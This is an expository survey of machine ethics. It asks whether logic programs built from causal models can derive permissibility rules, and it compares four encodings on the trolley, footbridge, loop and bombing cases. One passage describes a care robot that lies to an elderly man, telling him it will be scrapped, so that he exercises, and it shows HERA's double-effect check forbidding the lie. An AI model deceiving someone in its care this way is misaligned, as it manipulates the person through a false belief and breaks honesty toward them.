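# Machine ethics with logic programs: can permissibility rules be derived from causal models?

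## The question, the standard cases and the tools

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give machines the ability to make moral decisions. Some people work on it because they want autonomous machines to behave acceptably. Others think that programming a moral idea is a good way to find out how clear the idea is.

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, calls a cash machine an implicit ethical agent because its designers built in safeguards that make it check the customer's balance and pay out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to the facts of a situation and can work out what to do when those principles conflict. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that the difference may sometimes be one of degree, but takes explicit agents to be the proper target of the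 field.

This approach aims at explicit agents. A programmer describes a situation as a causal model, which consists of variables and equations stating how each depends on the others. The programmer then runs the model as a logic program (rules of the form "H if B") to determine which actions are permissible, meaning not morally forbidden. The question is how much of the verdict follows from the causal model and how much the programmer must add.

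Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which software learns from numerical rewards and a designer can try to reward good behaviour. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that scoring outcomes tends to bring in a consequentialist ethics, and that no ethical theory is widely enough accepted for engineers to just implement it. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) prefer logical rules mainly because people can read them, so a system can give the reasons for its decisions. More recently, *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a logic for Kant's formula of universal law.

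Two groups wrote most of the relevant programs. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, describe QUALM, a system that answers counterfactual questions about moral dilemmas. A group centred on the Technical University of Dresden reused their examples but objected that the earlier work offered no general method for dilemmas and no link to a theory of human reasoning. The Dresden group's main paper is *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality* (Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues, 2018). Both groups want to show that a program can express several moral theories, without defending any.

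### The three cases

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, with a driver who must choose a track. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Thomson gave the choice to a passer-by and added a version with a loop. Both philosophers put five people on the main track, which Dietz Saldanha and colleagues reduce to two for simplicity.

In the bystander case, a trolley whose conductor has fainted is heading for two people on the main track, and the banks are too steep for them to get off in time. Hank stands next to a switch that would send the trolley onto a side track, where one man is standing. If Hank throws the switch, the man dies and the two live.

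In the footbridge case, Ian is on a footbridge over the track, next to a heavy man, and there is no switch. If Ian throws the man into the path of the trolley, his body will stop it and the two people further along will live.

In the loop case, Ned can turn the trolley onto a side track that rejoins the main one. A heavy man is on the side track, and hitting him will kill him but slow the trolley enough for the two people on the main track to escape. Without him, the diversion would save nobody. Thomson judged this diversion permissible too, because she thought an extra bit of track could hardly make a major moral difference, but she reported that some people feel more uncomfortable about this case.

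The cases concern only what the agent may do. Everyone Thomson asked about Foot's driver agreed that the driver may turn the trolley, but only some thought the driver must. Reducing the five people to two doesn't change the causal structure, but it cuts the net saving from four lives to one, which matters to anyone who thinks a good end has to outweigh the harm by a clear margin.

### Logic programs

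Take a bathroom with one wall switch. A logic program for it might read:

    switch_up.
    power_on.
    lamp_on if switch_up and power_on and not ab.
    ab if bulb_dead.

Here `switch_up` and `power_on` are facts, which hold unconditionally. The lines containing "if" are rules. The computer starts from the facts and applies the rules until nothing new follows.

The "not" in the lamp rule is default negation, which treats a statement as false unless the program implies it. Nothing in the program implies `bulb_dead`, so `bulb_dead` counts as false. `ab`, short for "abnormal", therefore also counts as false, and `lamp_on` follows. If `bulb_dead` is added as a fact, `ab` becomes true and blocks the lamp rule, so `lamp_on` no longer follows.

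In classical deductive logic, an extra premise never cancels a conclusion, but moral rules seem to need a logic in which it can. Dyoub and colleagues treat it as widely accepted that ethical rules are default rules, which hold in general but allow exceptions. For example, one should keep a promise unless keeping it means leaving someone to drown. Handling exceptions this way has a drawback, because a danger that nobody wrote into the program counts as absent.

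### Causal models

Suppose that the same switch also works an extractor fan, and that the bathroom has no window. A causal model of the room has five variables, each with the value 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and three equations:

    Lamp = Switch × Power
    Fan = Switch × Power
    Bright = Lamp

`Switch` and `Power` get their values from outside the model. If both are 1, the equations imply that the lamp is lit, the fan is running and the room is bright.

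An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) represents this by replacing the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. For example, if someone unscrews the bulb, `Lamp = 0` replaces the old equation for the lamp. Solving the equations again gives `Bright = 0`, with the fan still running and the switch still up.

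The truth of a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different, can then be calculated. In this model, "Had the lamp been off, the room would have been dark" is true. "Had the lamp been off, the switch would have been down" is false, because intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. A person who looked in and saw no light might still reasonably guess that the switch was down.

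The same procedure can be used to define cause. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis, 2024) sets out the definition used by HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents": *a* causes *c* when both hold in the model and an intervention that flips *a* makes *c* false. This is a but-for cause, an event without which the effect would not have occurred. The lamp causes the brightness, but the fan does not, because the room stays bright with `Fan = 0`. The lamp is the means of lighting the room, and the noise of the fan is a side effect. If the light were a rescue and the noise a death, the same calculation would distinguish harm used as a means from harm as a side effect.

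### Three moral principles

The programs mostly draw on three principles. The course notes *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence* define utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a higher utility, where utility is a number for how good or bad the consequences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the second principle, under which one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of bringing about a good result, even where it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same result. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the third, the doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting in order that a harm occurs from acting because it will occur, and rules out only the former.

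Kamm distinguishes acting because an effect will occur from acting in order to bring it about. Suppose a host wants to give a party for fun, but would not do so if it meant cleaning up alone. The host gives the party because the guests will feel indebted and help, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Kamm applies the distinction to the loop case, where the agent diverts the trolley because it will hit the man, not in order to hit him. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*, doubts that the distinction fits this case.

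The three cases appeal to programmers largely because each of these principles gives a different set of verdicts on them. According to Dietz Saldanha and colleagues, the utilitarian view permits the life-saving act in all three cases, triple effect permits it in the bystander and loop cases, and double effect permits it only in the bystander case.

### Five premises

The argument that a program of this kind can derive permissibility has five premises.

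1. *A program can compute what an action causes.* This is the best supported of the five. From a description of the bystander case, the Dresden program derives the trolley's run downhill and each death as separate steps, and ends with two dead if Hank does nothing and one dead if Hank changes the switch. It can only do so because somebody listed the relevant facts, among them that a trolley kills a person standing on its track.

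2. *The model contains the causal distinctions that matter morally.* Saptawijaya and Pereira ask, of a harm E and a goal G, whether G would have failed had E not happened. If so, the harm was instrumental, and double effect forbids the act. But the traditional formulations of double effect that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects also require that the agent not intend the harm and that the good be in proportion to it. The equations for a trolley have no variable for what Hank intends.

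3. *One general rule with stated exceptions captures permission.* Dietz Saldanha and colleagues hope for a rule on which an action is permissible if it does something good and nothing abnormal is known about it. Deckert, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues (2019), in *Human Reasoning, Computational Logic, and Ethical Decision Making*, repeat the hope and add that a direct intentional kill is an abnormality. Both present the rule as a goal. There is some reason to doubt that so short a rule exists, since critics of double effect suspect that even its standard examples share no single principle and form a loose family of exceptions to the ban on killing. If they are right, the list of abnormalities may have no natural end.

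4. *A programmer can specify "good" and "abnormal" without deciding each case by hand.* Dietz Saldanha and colleagues acknowledge that their general rule still needs a formal account of "something good", and very likely one of "something bad". The course notes run into the same difficulty with prohibitions: a programmer needs to know what is wrong in order to prohibit it, and so the deepest problem in machine ethics looks like one of philosophy and not of engineering.

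5. *The method extends beyond hand-written examples.* The Dresden group calls its own examples hand-crafted and wanted to treat cases from the Moral Machine, a website of dilemmas for driverless cars, automatically. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises a similar worry about HERA, whose causal models a person has to build in advance and which the agent cannot revise when circumstances change. Moor thought the lack of common-sense knowledge in computers the most serious objection to robot ethics, though that was in 2009, long before language models could turn a paragraph of English into code.

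Some of these premises matter more than others. If the method never gets past hand-written examples, it may still give a correct account of a few cases and be of some use to philosophers. But if "abnormal" only records a verdict the programmer had already reached, the program derives no permissibility rules, however good its causal reasoning is.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that permissibility rules can be derived from causal models has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, permissibility follows from the causal model alone. In the weak version, it follows from the model plus a few general moral inputs, such as a value for each kind of outcome or a ban on using a death as a means.

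The strong claim is hard to believe in its plainest form. Suppose the bathroom is rewired so that the second wire from the switch runs to a device that kills the person next door, but the variable is still named `Fan`. The equations stay the same, yet turning on the light is no longer permissible. A defender can reply that a causal model includes what its variables stand for, so a model with a death in it is a different model. Even if we accept this, the program still needs a moral input specifying that deaths matter a great deal and fan noise hardly at all.

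HERA's causal models come with utilities, as Dennis describes, and its check for double effect uses their signs and their sum. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), which adds a Kantian principle to the same library, represents situations as models and ethical principles as separate logical formulae, so a user can hold the model fixed and change the principle. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) lists consequentialist calculation, the doctrine of double effect and the Pareto principle from economics (roughly, prefer what makes someone better off and nobody worse off) among the sources of HERA's constraints. When those principles disagree about a case, the causal model cannot determine which of them to use.

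That leaves the weak claim as the serious candidate, and it depends heavily on what counts as "few" and "general". A value for a human life, entered once and used in every case, is a general input. A line declaring it abnormal to throw this man off this bridge is specific to one case, and with enough such lines a programmer can get any verdict from any model. The Dresden footbridge program comes close to containing such a line. It includes as a fact, rather than deriving, that throwing the man down is an intentional direct kill, although Dietz Saldanha and colleagues say that the same conclusion follows from the specification of the action, in which the man's death is a direct effect.

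## How a causal model is written as a logic program

A program that derives permissibility must first work out what each action would cause. The most direct way to do this is to turn the equations of a causal model into rules. The bathroom model then reads:

    lamp if switch and power.
    fan if switch and power.
    bright if lamp.

Rückschloß and Weitkämper worked out when this translation is safe in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025). They read "H if B" as "B causes H". If several rules share the head H, each gives a separate way to bring H about. To intervene on a variable, the programmer deletes every rule with that variable as its head, then adds the variable as a fact if the intervention makes it true. For example, to model unscrewing the bulb, the programmer deletes the lamp rule.

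Circular causes make trouble. Suppose a fire in either of two neighbouring houses spreads to the other:

    fire1 if start1.
    fire2 if start2.
    fire1 if fire2.
    fire2 if fire1.

If no fire starts in either house, neither should burn. But if the rules are read as equations, they have a second solution in which each house burns because the other does. Answer set programming uses the stable model semantics, which discards this solution because the two fires support only each other.

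Circular rules cause a worse problem when the circle includes a "not". In another of their examples, pests survive when it is hot, and surviving pests stay in a field unless the farmer applies toxin. A farmer who isn't ecological applies toxin if there are pests. On a hot day with such a farmer, the program has no stable model, so it implies that hot weather makes the farmer ecological.

A stratified program, in which no statement depends on itself through a "not", always has exactly one stable model. Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that interventions on such a program affect only what lies downstream. This supports the first premise well, but the proof does not cover counterfactuals, which combine an observation with an intervention.

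Researchers in machine ethics have used at least four encodings. They differ in whether they represent time, what counts as a cause, and how much of the causal reasoning the computer does.

### Three truth values

The Dresden group uses the weak completion semantics, which it designed to match how people reason. In this semantics, a statement can be true, false or unknown. The draft book *The Weak Completion Semantics* (2019) starts from experiments that the psychologist Ruth Byrne first ran in the 1980s. Participants learned that a woman had an essay to write, and that if she had one, she would study late in the library. 96% concluded that she would study late. When other participants also read that she would study late if the library was open, only 38% drew that conclusion, a drop that classical logic can't explain.

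To "weakly complete" a program, one collects all the rules with the same head, joins their conditions with "or", and replaces "if" with "if and only if". Statements that are not the head of any rule stay unknown, whereas the usual completion makes them false.

In the earlier program for the bathroom lamp, default negation made `bulb_dead` false, so the lamp came on. Under weak completion, `bulb_dead` is unknown, so `ab` and the state of the lamp are unknown too. To conclude that the lamp comes on, the programmer has to add an explicit assumption, `bulb_dead if false`. This gives limited protection against ignorance, because an unresolved danger can block a conclusion until somebody settles it, but only if a rule mentions that danger.

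The computer finds the answer in rounds, starting with every statement unknown. In each round, it marks a statement true if at least one rule for it has a true condition. It marks a statement false if the statement has at least one rule and all its rules have false conditions. It stops when a round changes nothing.

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues prove that every program has a least model under this semantics and that the rounds lead to it.

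The programs use Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, in which true is 1, unknown is ½ and false is 0. The ​statement "x if and only if y" has the value 1 − |x − y|, so "unknown if and only if unknown" is true. A statement can therefore stay unknown while the rule that defines it remains true. In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, "unknown if and only if unknown" is unknown.

The second is that each round can add truth values but never changes or removes those assigned in earlier rounds. Adding a rule to the program can still overturn a conclusion, but then the computation starts again.

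A least model always exists, but it may leave more unknown than one would like. If no fire starts in either of the two houses, each fire's truth value still depends on the other's, so both stay unknown. The well-founded semantics, another three-valued reading of logic programs, makes both fires false, which matches common sense. According to the draft book, the two semantics agree after a suitable transformation of the program, provided the program contains no circle of this kind.

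### The bystander case, state by state

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues represent a situation as a multiset, a collection in which order doesn't matter but repetition does. They take the idea from the fluent calculus, a logic of action in which each action uses up some items and produces others. The bystander case starts like this:

    state:  t0, c0, m, h1, h1, h2
    deaths: none

The trolley is on track segment 0 (`t0`), which is clear (`c0`), and the switch points to the main track (`m`). There are two humans on segment 1 and one on segment 2. Each death will add a `d` to the second collection. Four facts, paraphrased here, describe what the trolley can do:

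    downhill: t0, c0, m   becomes   t1, c0, m
    downhill: t0, c0, s   becomes   t2, c0, s
    kill:     t1, h1      becomes   t1, and one death
    kill:     t2, h2      becomes   t2, and one death

Hank's options are the program's starting facts. Doing nothing leads to the state above, and changing the switch leads to the same state with `s` in place of `m`. A recursive rule adds the states that follow. If an option leads to a state that contains everything a trolley move needs, and the move is not abnormal, then the option also leads to the state after the move. Both `downhill` and `kill` are assumed not to be abnormal, so the trolley's moves are indirect effects of Hank's choice.

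Starting from no information, the computer establishes the following:

| Round | If Hank does nothing | If Hank changes the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trolley on segment 0, switch to main, no deaths | Trolley on segment 0, switch to side, no deaths |
| 2 | Trolley on segment 1, no deaths | Trolley on segment 2, no deaths |
| 3 | First person on segment 1 dies | Man on segment 2 dies |
| 4 | Second person on segment 1 dies | No further move |

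The fifth round adds nothing. Doing nothing leads to the final state `t1, c0, m, h2`, with two deaths, and changing the switch leads to `t2, c0, s, h1, h1`, with one death.

The program derives the result that doing nothing leads to two deaths, which was not given as an input. Every state along the way stays true in the least model, including the first one with no deaths, and nothing in the model marks the last state as final, though the table might suggest otherwise. A rule that compares death tolls therefore needs a way to pick out the final states.

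The program also treats the statement that changing the switch kills two people as unknown rather than false, because the recursive rule refers to possible moves that the program neither lists nor rules out. To see that the two people survive, a reader has to find two copies of `h1` in the last state.

The footbridge program derives much less. Its starting fact for throwing the man down already contains one death and leaves out the item that marks segment 1 as clear, so the trolley can't move. The programmer has already worked out that the man will die and that his body will block the track, so the program derives neither the harm nor the rescue for the act that people find most troubling.

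Counterfactuals also require new starting facts. To ask what would have happened with nobody on the side track, the programmer replaces `h2` with `c2` (segment 2 is clear) and runs the program again. Deckert and colleagues show that the trolley then runs onto the side track and no further move applies. Editing the initial situation works well for questions about who was standing where, but less well for questions about an event halfway through the story, because the encoding has no general operation for cutting an event off from its causes.

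### When the computation never finishes

The least model always exists, but the computer may not reach it in any finite number of rounds. One of the examples that Dietz Saldanha and colleagues give has this form:

    reached(0).
    reached(n+1) if reached(n).
    gap if not reached(n).

The first round makes `reached(0)` true, the second makes `reached(1)` true, and so on. There is one rule for `gap` for each number, and `gap` becomes false only when the conditions of all these rules are false. After a million rounds, `reached(1000000)` is still unknown, so `gap` is unknown too. Since the program reaches every number, `gap` does become false, but only after all the finite rounds and then one more, written ω + 1 steps.

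The same thing can happen with multisets, because an action that adds an item to the state each time it occurs produces an endless series of new states. But if there are finitely many kinds of item and a limit on the size of a state, there are finitely many statements to settle. Each round before the last settles at least one, so the computation eventually ends.

The trolley programs meet this condition because their largest state has six items and no move increases that number. The `kill` move, for example, replaces a human with a death. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues think such limits are reasonable for episodes of human reasoning. In a model where new people keep arriving, the programmer would have to impose a limit.

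The group also had to change the fluent calculus. The original version started from the principle that an empty plan leaves every state unchanged, which has infinitely many instances. The revised version instead has one starting fact for each of the agent's options. This keeps the computation small, but Hank can act only once. To represent someone who throws the switch and then runs to warn the man on the side track, a programmer would have to add to this version.

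### Explain, intervene, predict

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, start from counterfactuals, which they evaluate with a three-step procedure devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl: explain what happened, intervene on the model, and predict the result. Their version determines whether the counterfactual holds, instead of calculating probabilities as Pearl's does.

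Their main example is a forest fire:

    fire if barbecue and dry_leaves.
    fire if no_barbecue and lightning and dry_leaves
            and leaves_on_ground.
    lightning if storm.
    leaves_on_ground if storm.
    dry_leaves.

The rules don't determine whether there was a storm or a barbecue. To explain an observation, the computer may assume that either one happened or didn't. This is called abduction. The question is whether the statement "If there had been no lightning, there would have been no forest fire" is true.

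The observations to explain are lightning, a fire and leaves on the ground. Two sets of assumptions explain them: a storm without a barbecue, or a storm with one. The computer adds one of these sets to the program.

*Intervene.* The computer rewrites the rules for lightning, using two reserved conditions:

    lightning if make(lightning).
    lightning if storm and not make_not(lightning).

It then adds `make_not(lightning)` as a fact, which blocks the second rule. The storm still happened, so there are still leaves on the ground.

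*Predict.* Under the first explanation there was no barbecue, so without lightning neither fire rule applies and there is no fire. The counterfactual is therefore true. Under the second, the barbecue sets the dry leaves alight anyway, so the counterfactual is false.

The reserved conditions have the same effect as deleting a rule but leave it in place. Pereira and Saptawijaya prefer this because the intervention is only hypothetical and the program may need its old rules later to justify an answer. Cancelling `make_not(lightning)` restores the actual situation.

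An intervention can apply to a whole class of things, as in "If bats were not mammals, they would not have warm blood". Pereira and Saptawijaya also suggest running the procedure in reverse, so that the computer searches for an intervention that would have prevented some wrong. An agent could then work out what it might have done differently.

The weak point is the choice between explanations. Pereira and Saptawijaya call it a pragmatic issue, which a programmer can settle with constraints or preferences. In their worked example, they prefer the storm alone because it assumes fewer events. That preference is sensible, but whether a barbecue took place is a question of fact. If the example had an arsonist in place of the lightning, the arsonist's act would be a but-for cause of the fire under one explanation but not the other. Two programmers who agreed on every causal rule could therefore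 disagree about whether the arsonist caused the fire.

The rules also don't represent the order of events unless the programmer adds times to the statements. Without times, they can express that a storm causes lightning, but not that the storm came before the lightning.

### Events in time, with the ethics kept apart

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, wanted the program to do the moral reasoning instead of the programmer. They objected to an earlier trolley program by Pereira and Saptawijaya (2007). Its rule for pushing a man labelled the resulting killing "intentional", and its rule for the switch labelled the killing "not intentional". The programmer had put the moral distinction in by hand and would have to do so again for every new case. This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to the forest-fire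 procedure, which uses an intervention to determine what depends on what.

The program has two layers. The lower layer contains no ethics and uses a simplified event calculus, a logic in which an event can start or end a condition, and most conditions persist until an event ends them. Time passes in whole steps. The agent acts at time 0, and afterwards "automatic" events happen whenever their preconditions hold.

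In the trolley model there are five people on section 4 of the main track, one on section 3 of the side track and one on a bridge. The agent can throw the switch or push the person off the bridge. A train on one section runs to the next. If it meets people it crashes, which kills them and stops the train. The solver picks one action and works out what follows:

- If the agent throws the switch at time 0, the train runs along the side track and hits the one person there at time 4.
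- If the agent pushes the person off the bridge at time 0, that person lands on section 2 of the main track, and the train hits them at time 2.

The upper layer lists rights and classifies an event as undesirable if it takes one of them away. It applies the doctrine of double effect and discards any solution with an impermissible action, which leaves only the solution with the switch. A programmer can replace this layer without changing the description of the train.

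Berreby and colleagues also reject the but-for definition of cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands by with a second rock, ready to throw if she doesn't. Suzy's throw plainly broke the bottle, but it is not a but-for cause, because the bottle would have shattered anyway if she hadn't thrown.

Under this definition, an event causes the conditions it brings about, a condition causes the events it enables, and causes can form chains. A chain leads to the broken bottle from Suzy's throw but not from Billy, who never threw.

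Prevention has its own definition. One event prevents another if it removes something the other needed, everything else the other needed was in place, and the other never happens. The program can therefore derive that the switch prevents the crash with the five people, whereas in the Dresden program their survival can only be read off the final state.

This is the richest of the four encodings, but its physical accuracy depends on the facts someone entered. In the published solution for the switch, the train's first run along the main track happens at time 0, as does the switch. At time 1 the train is therefore on both tracks, and no rule in the program prevents this. The journey along the main track goes no further only because another event interrupts it.

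The rule for consequences also has a gap, because it ignores the order of events once they have happened. Suppose Anna turns on a lamp, reads by it and turns it off, and an hour later Ben turns it on. Ben's action produces light, and light enabled Anna to read, so the rule counts Ben as a cause of her earlier reading. This problem doesn't arise in the trolley case, where the train passes each point once, but a story with repeated events would need a more careful rule. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) continues this work with another implementation of causality in answer set programming.

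### Equations with intentions and utilities

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, leave out time altogether. Their causal agency model consists of actions, consequences, a true/false equation for each consequence, the agent's options, a list of what the agent intends by each action, and a utility for every action and consequence. For the trolley the equations are:

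    one_dies  = throw_switch
    five_die  = not throw_switch

The utilities are −1 for the death of the one and −5 for the death of the five, with +1 and +5 for their survival. When throwing the switch, the agent intends to throw it and intends the five not to die. Unlike a bare set of equations, the model can represent these intentions, but the programmer specifies them. The only causal check is that the action must influence whatever the agent intends by it.

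Lindner and colleagues don't allow circular equations. The computer can therefore work through a model level by level, starting with the consequences that depend only on actions, then those that depend on the first ones, and so on. It always finishes with a single answer. The problem of the two burning houses can't arise, because it requires circular equations.

HERA is a model checker, a program that tests whether a logical formula holds in a model, and not itself a logic program. Its equations convert easily into rules, however. Another of its examples is an overloaded boat that will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea:

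    ship_sinks if not throw_man.
    man_dies if throw_man.
    man_dies if ship_sinks.
    others_die if ship_sinks.

If the crew throws the man overboard, he dies. HERA's but-for test checks whether the throw caused his death by setting `throw_man` to false. The ship then sinks and the man dies anyway, so the test does not count the throw as a cause. The Suzy and Billy example has the same problem. Under Berreby and colleagues' definition, the throw would count as a cause because a chain would lead from it to the drowning. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that there are more elaborate definitions but set them aside as irrelevant to their paper's purposes.

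So two reasonable programs can encode the same facts about the boat but give different results for what the crew caused. This is a problem for the first premise, because a computer can calculate what an action causes only after someone has chosen a definition of cause, and that choice matters a lot when there is a backup cause.

The trolley equations have a different weakness. They contain no trolley, track or collision, and the first one directly encodes that throwing the switch kills the man. The computer therefore derives almost nothing about the physical world, but it can intervene on the equations and test what depends on what. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the models contain no explicit agents. They also describe a version that handles uncertainty about what is good or bad, but they leave uncertainty about causes to future work.

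### What the programmer has to supply

| Encoding | The programmer supplies | The computer works out |
|---|---|---|
| Dietz Saldanha and colleagues | A starting state for each option and each counterfactual, the possible moves, and the assumption that each move is normal | The later states and the deaths in each |
| Pereira and Saptawijaya | The causal rules, the list of things it may assume, and a way to choose between explanations | The possible explanations and the result of an intervention |
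| Berreby and colleagues | The initial situation, the preconditions and effects of each event, and which events take priority | A timeline, with what each event caused or prevented |
| Lindner and colleagues | Equations from actions to outcomes, intentions, utilities and options | The outcomes of each option and the but-for causes |

In every row, the programmer writes the individual causal links and the computer joins them up. This achieves more when the links are small, because small links can be reused. Berreby and colleagues write links such as "a train on one section runs to the next", which still apply if the people stand somewhere else, whereas a link such as "throwing the switch kills the man" works for only one story.

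Even small causal links in these programs depend on assumptions specific to each model, not on a general theory of how trolleys behave. In Berreby and colleagues' model, the train stops at the first people it hits, so if two people are on successive sections of the main track, the death of one saves the other. In the Dresden group's model, the trolley carries on and kills the next person on its segment, so two people on segment 1 both die.

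All four encodings also treat outcomes as certain, so a switch always works and a man on the track always dies. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026), a later paper with the same main title, attaches probabilities to causal rules and defines interventions for them, even where the rules are circular. In one example, a doorbell rings and each of two people will answer it if the other doesn't. The method gives each person a probability of one half of answering. The same pattern could describe two bystanders at a switch, each of whom will act only if the other holds back.

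It would be useful for a computer to learn the links from data, but observations alone don't settle which way causes run. As Rückschloß and Weitkämper point out, smokers are more likely to carry matches, so matches are evidence of smoking, but giving people matches doesn't make them smoke. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) investigates whether programs learned from probabilistic data can answer questions about interventions. In the moral programs described here, a person still decides which way each arrow points.

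## Telling harm used as a means from harm as a side effect

A program that follows the doctrine of double effect has to determine who dies and whether each death brought about the rescue or only accompanied it. According to the second premise, a causal model contains enough information to do this.

The test that Pereira and Saptawijaya apply to a harm E and a goal G is whether this counterfactual is true:

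*If E had not happened, G would not have happened.*

If it is true, the harm was a means and the act is impermissible. If it is false, the harm was a side effect.

### Two bombers

A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending a war. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, which ends the war, and foresees that the same number of civilians nearby will die. With the abbreviations spelled out, the program for the terror bomber is:

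    war_ends if terror.
    terror if civilians_killed.
    civilians_killed if civilian_area_bombed.
    civilian_area_bombed if terror_bombing.

The program for the tactical bomber is:

    war_ends if target_destroyed.
    target_destroyed if tactical_bombing.
    civilians_killed if tactical_bombing.

The computer follows the same three steps as in the forest-fire example. It infers the bombing from the observation that civilians died and the war ended, since nothing else can explain both. It then blocks the rule for `civilians_killed` and checks whether the war still ends. In the terror program, `terror` becomes false, which makes `war_ends` false, so the killings were a means. In the tactical program, the target is destroyed whether or not civilians die, so the war still ends and the killings were a side effect.

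The two programs give different results only because their causal rules differ. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci argues that the usual story leaves open whether the two bombers' worlds are otherwise identical. If they aren't, the other differences between them may explain the moral difference without appeal to double effect.

Suppose instead that a single raid would end the war both by destroying a factory and by terrorising the people who live around it. One pilot flies the raid to destroy the factory and another to terrorise the people. The same rules describe both raids, so no test that uses only those rules can distinguish between the pilots. The counterfactual test permits both raids because the war would have ended without the killings.

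### The loop and the loop-push case

Pereira and Saptawijaya's program for the loop case is:

    saved if hit.
    hit if trolley_on_side and man_on_side.
    trolley_on_side if divert.
    man_on_side.

Blocking `hit` makes `saved` false, so the collision is a means and double effect forbids the diversion.

Triple effect is more permissive, since it allows an agent to act because a harm will occur. To model this, Pereira and Saptawijaya add a counterfactual that tests whether the agent deliberately put the man in the trolley's path: "Had nobody pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him." Nothing in the loop program could explain a push, so the counterfactual isn't valid. The man was already on the track, so triple effect permits the diversion.

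In the loop-push case, the side track is empty at first, and the agent both diverts the trolley and pushes a man onto the side track. The only change to the program is that the fact `man_on_side` becomes the rule `man_on_side if push`. Without the collision nobody would be saved, and without the push there would be no collision. Both counterfactuals are now valid, so both doctrines forbid the plan.

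The extra test gives the intended verdicts, but it checks how the man came to be on the track, whereas Kamm's distinction depends on the agent's reasons. Suppose the man is on the side track because Ned kindly gave him a lift to work that morning. Had Ned not given him a lift, the trolley would not have hit him, so the test, applied to the lift, would forbid the diversion. Yet the test would permit Ned to divert the trolley in order to kill a man he hates, as long as Ned had no part in the man's being there. A programmer can avoid the first result by testing only for pushes, but must then decide by hand which earlier acts matter.

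### Removing the person

The Dresden group's test imagines the case without the person on the side track, instead of without the harm. Hank considers whether diverting the trolley would still save the two people if the side track were empty. The program of Dietz Saldanha and colleagues permits changing the switch if this leads to fewer deaths than doing nothing, nobody would die if the switch were changed and the side track were empty, and nothing abnormal is known about the change. The bystander case meets all three conditions. In the loop case, a trolley diverted onto an empty side track would come back round and kill the two people, so double effect forbids the diversion.

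To model triple effect, the group distinguishes direct from indirect intentional killing. In the loop case, flipping the switch doesn't kill anyone directly, because the trolley does that later, so the diversion is permissible. Throwing the man off the footbridge is a direct killing, so it remains forbidden.

This doctrine is different from Pereira and Saptawijaya's, and the two probably differ on the loop-push case. If a programmer writes "push the man and change the switch" as one option, with the man alive on the side track at the start, the trolley kills him in a later move. His death is then indirect, so the Dresden version would permit the plan. A programmer could rewrite the footbridge case the same way, because the trolley also kills the man there. The Dresden program avoids this result because its starting fact for the throw already includes the death.

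Removing the person can also remove too much, because it takes away his actions along with his death. Suppose a signalman on the side track has to hold down a lever for the diversion to work, and the trolley then kills him. Without him the two people would die, so the Dresden test treats him as a means. But they would still have lived if he had somehow survived, so his death did not help save them.

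### Adding intentions and a balance of good

In HERA, the causal test is only one part of double effect. Lindner and colleagues make an act permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral, so its own utility is at least 0.
2. The agent intends no consequence with negative utility.
3. The agent intends at least one consequence with positive utility.
4. No consequence with negative utility is a but-for cause of a consequence with positive utility.
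5. The utilities of the act's direct consequences add up to more than 0.

A "direct" consequence here is any consequence of which the act is a but-for cause, even at the end of a long chain.

In one example, a care robot must get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. The robot tells him, falsely, that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. This false belief motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthy. The belief has a utility of −1 and his health +5, for a total of 4, and the robot intends only his health. The lie therefore meets every condition of double effect except the fourth. An intervention that removes the false belief also removes the motivation, the exercise and the health, so the belief is a means and double effect forbids the lie.

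HERA's five conditions don't compare an act with its alternatives, as many versions of the doctrine do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a traditional formulation under which an agent who could achieve the good without the harm should do so, and adds that plausible accounts require agents to minimise harm. Suppose Hank can send the trolley onto a side track with one man on it or onto an empty one. Choosing the occupied track saves five people and kills one as an unintended side effect, so it meets all five conditions, even though the empty track would save the five without killing anyone.

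*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) requires that an act's bad effects not be a means to its good ones. It also requires that the act not be forbidden, that its net utility exceed a positive threshold, and that the agent intend good effects and no bad ones. Finally, if there are bad effects, the agent must prefer not to be in the situation at all, so that the act is unavoidable. The implementation omits this last condition because it needs difficult counterfactual reasoning.

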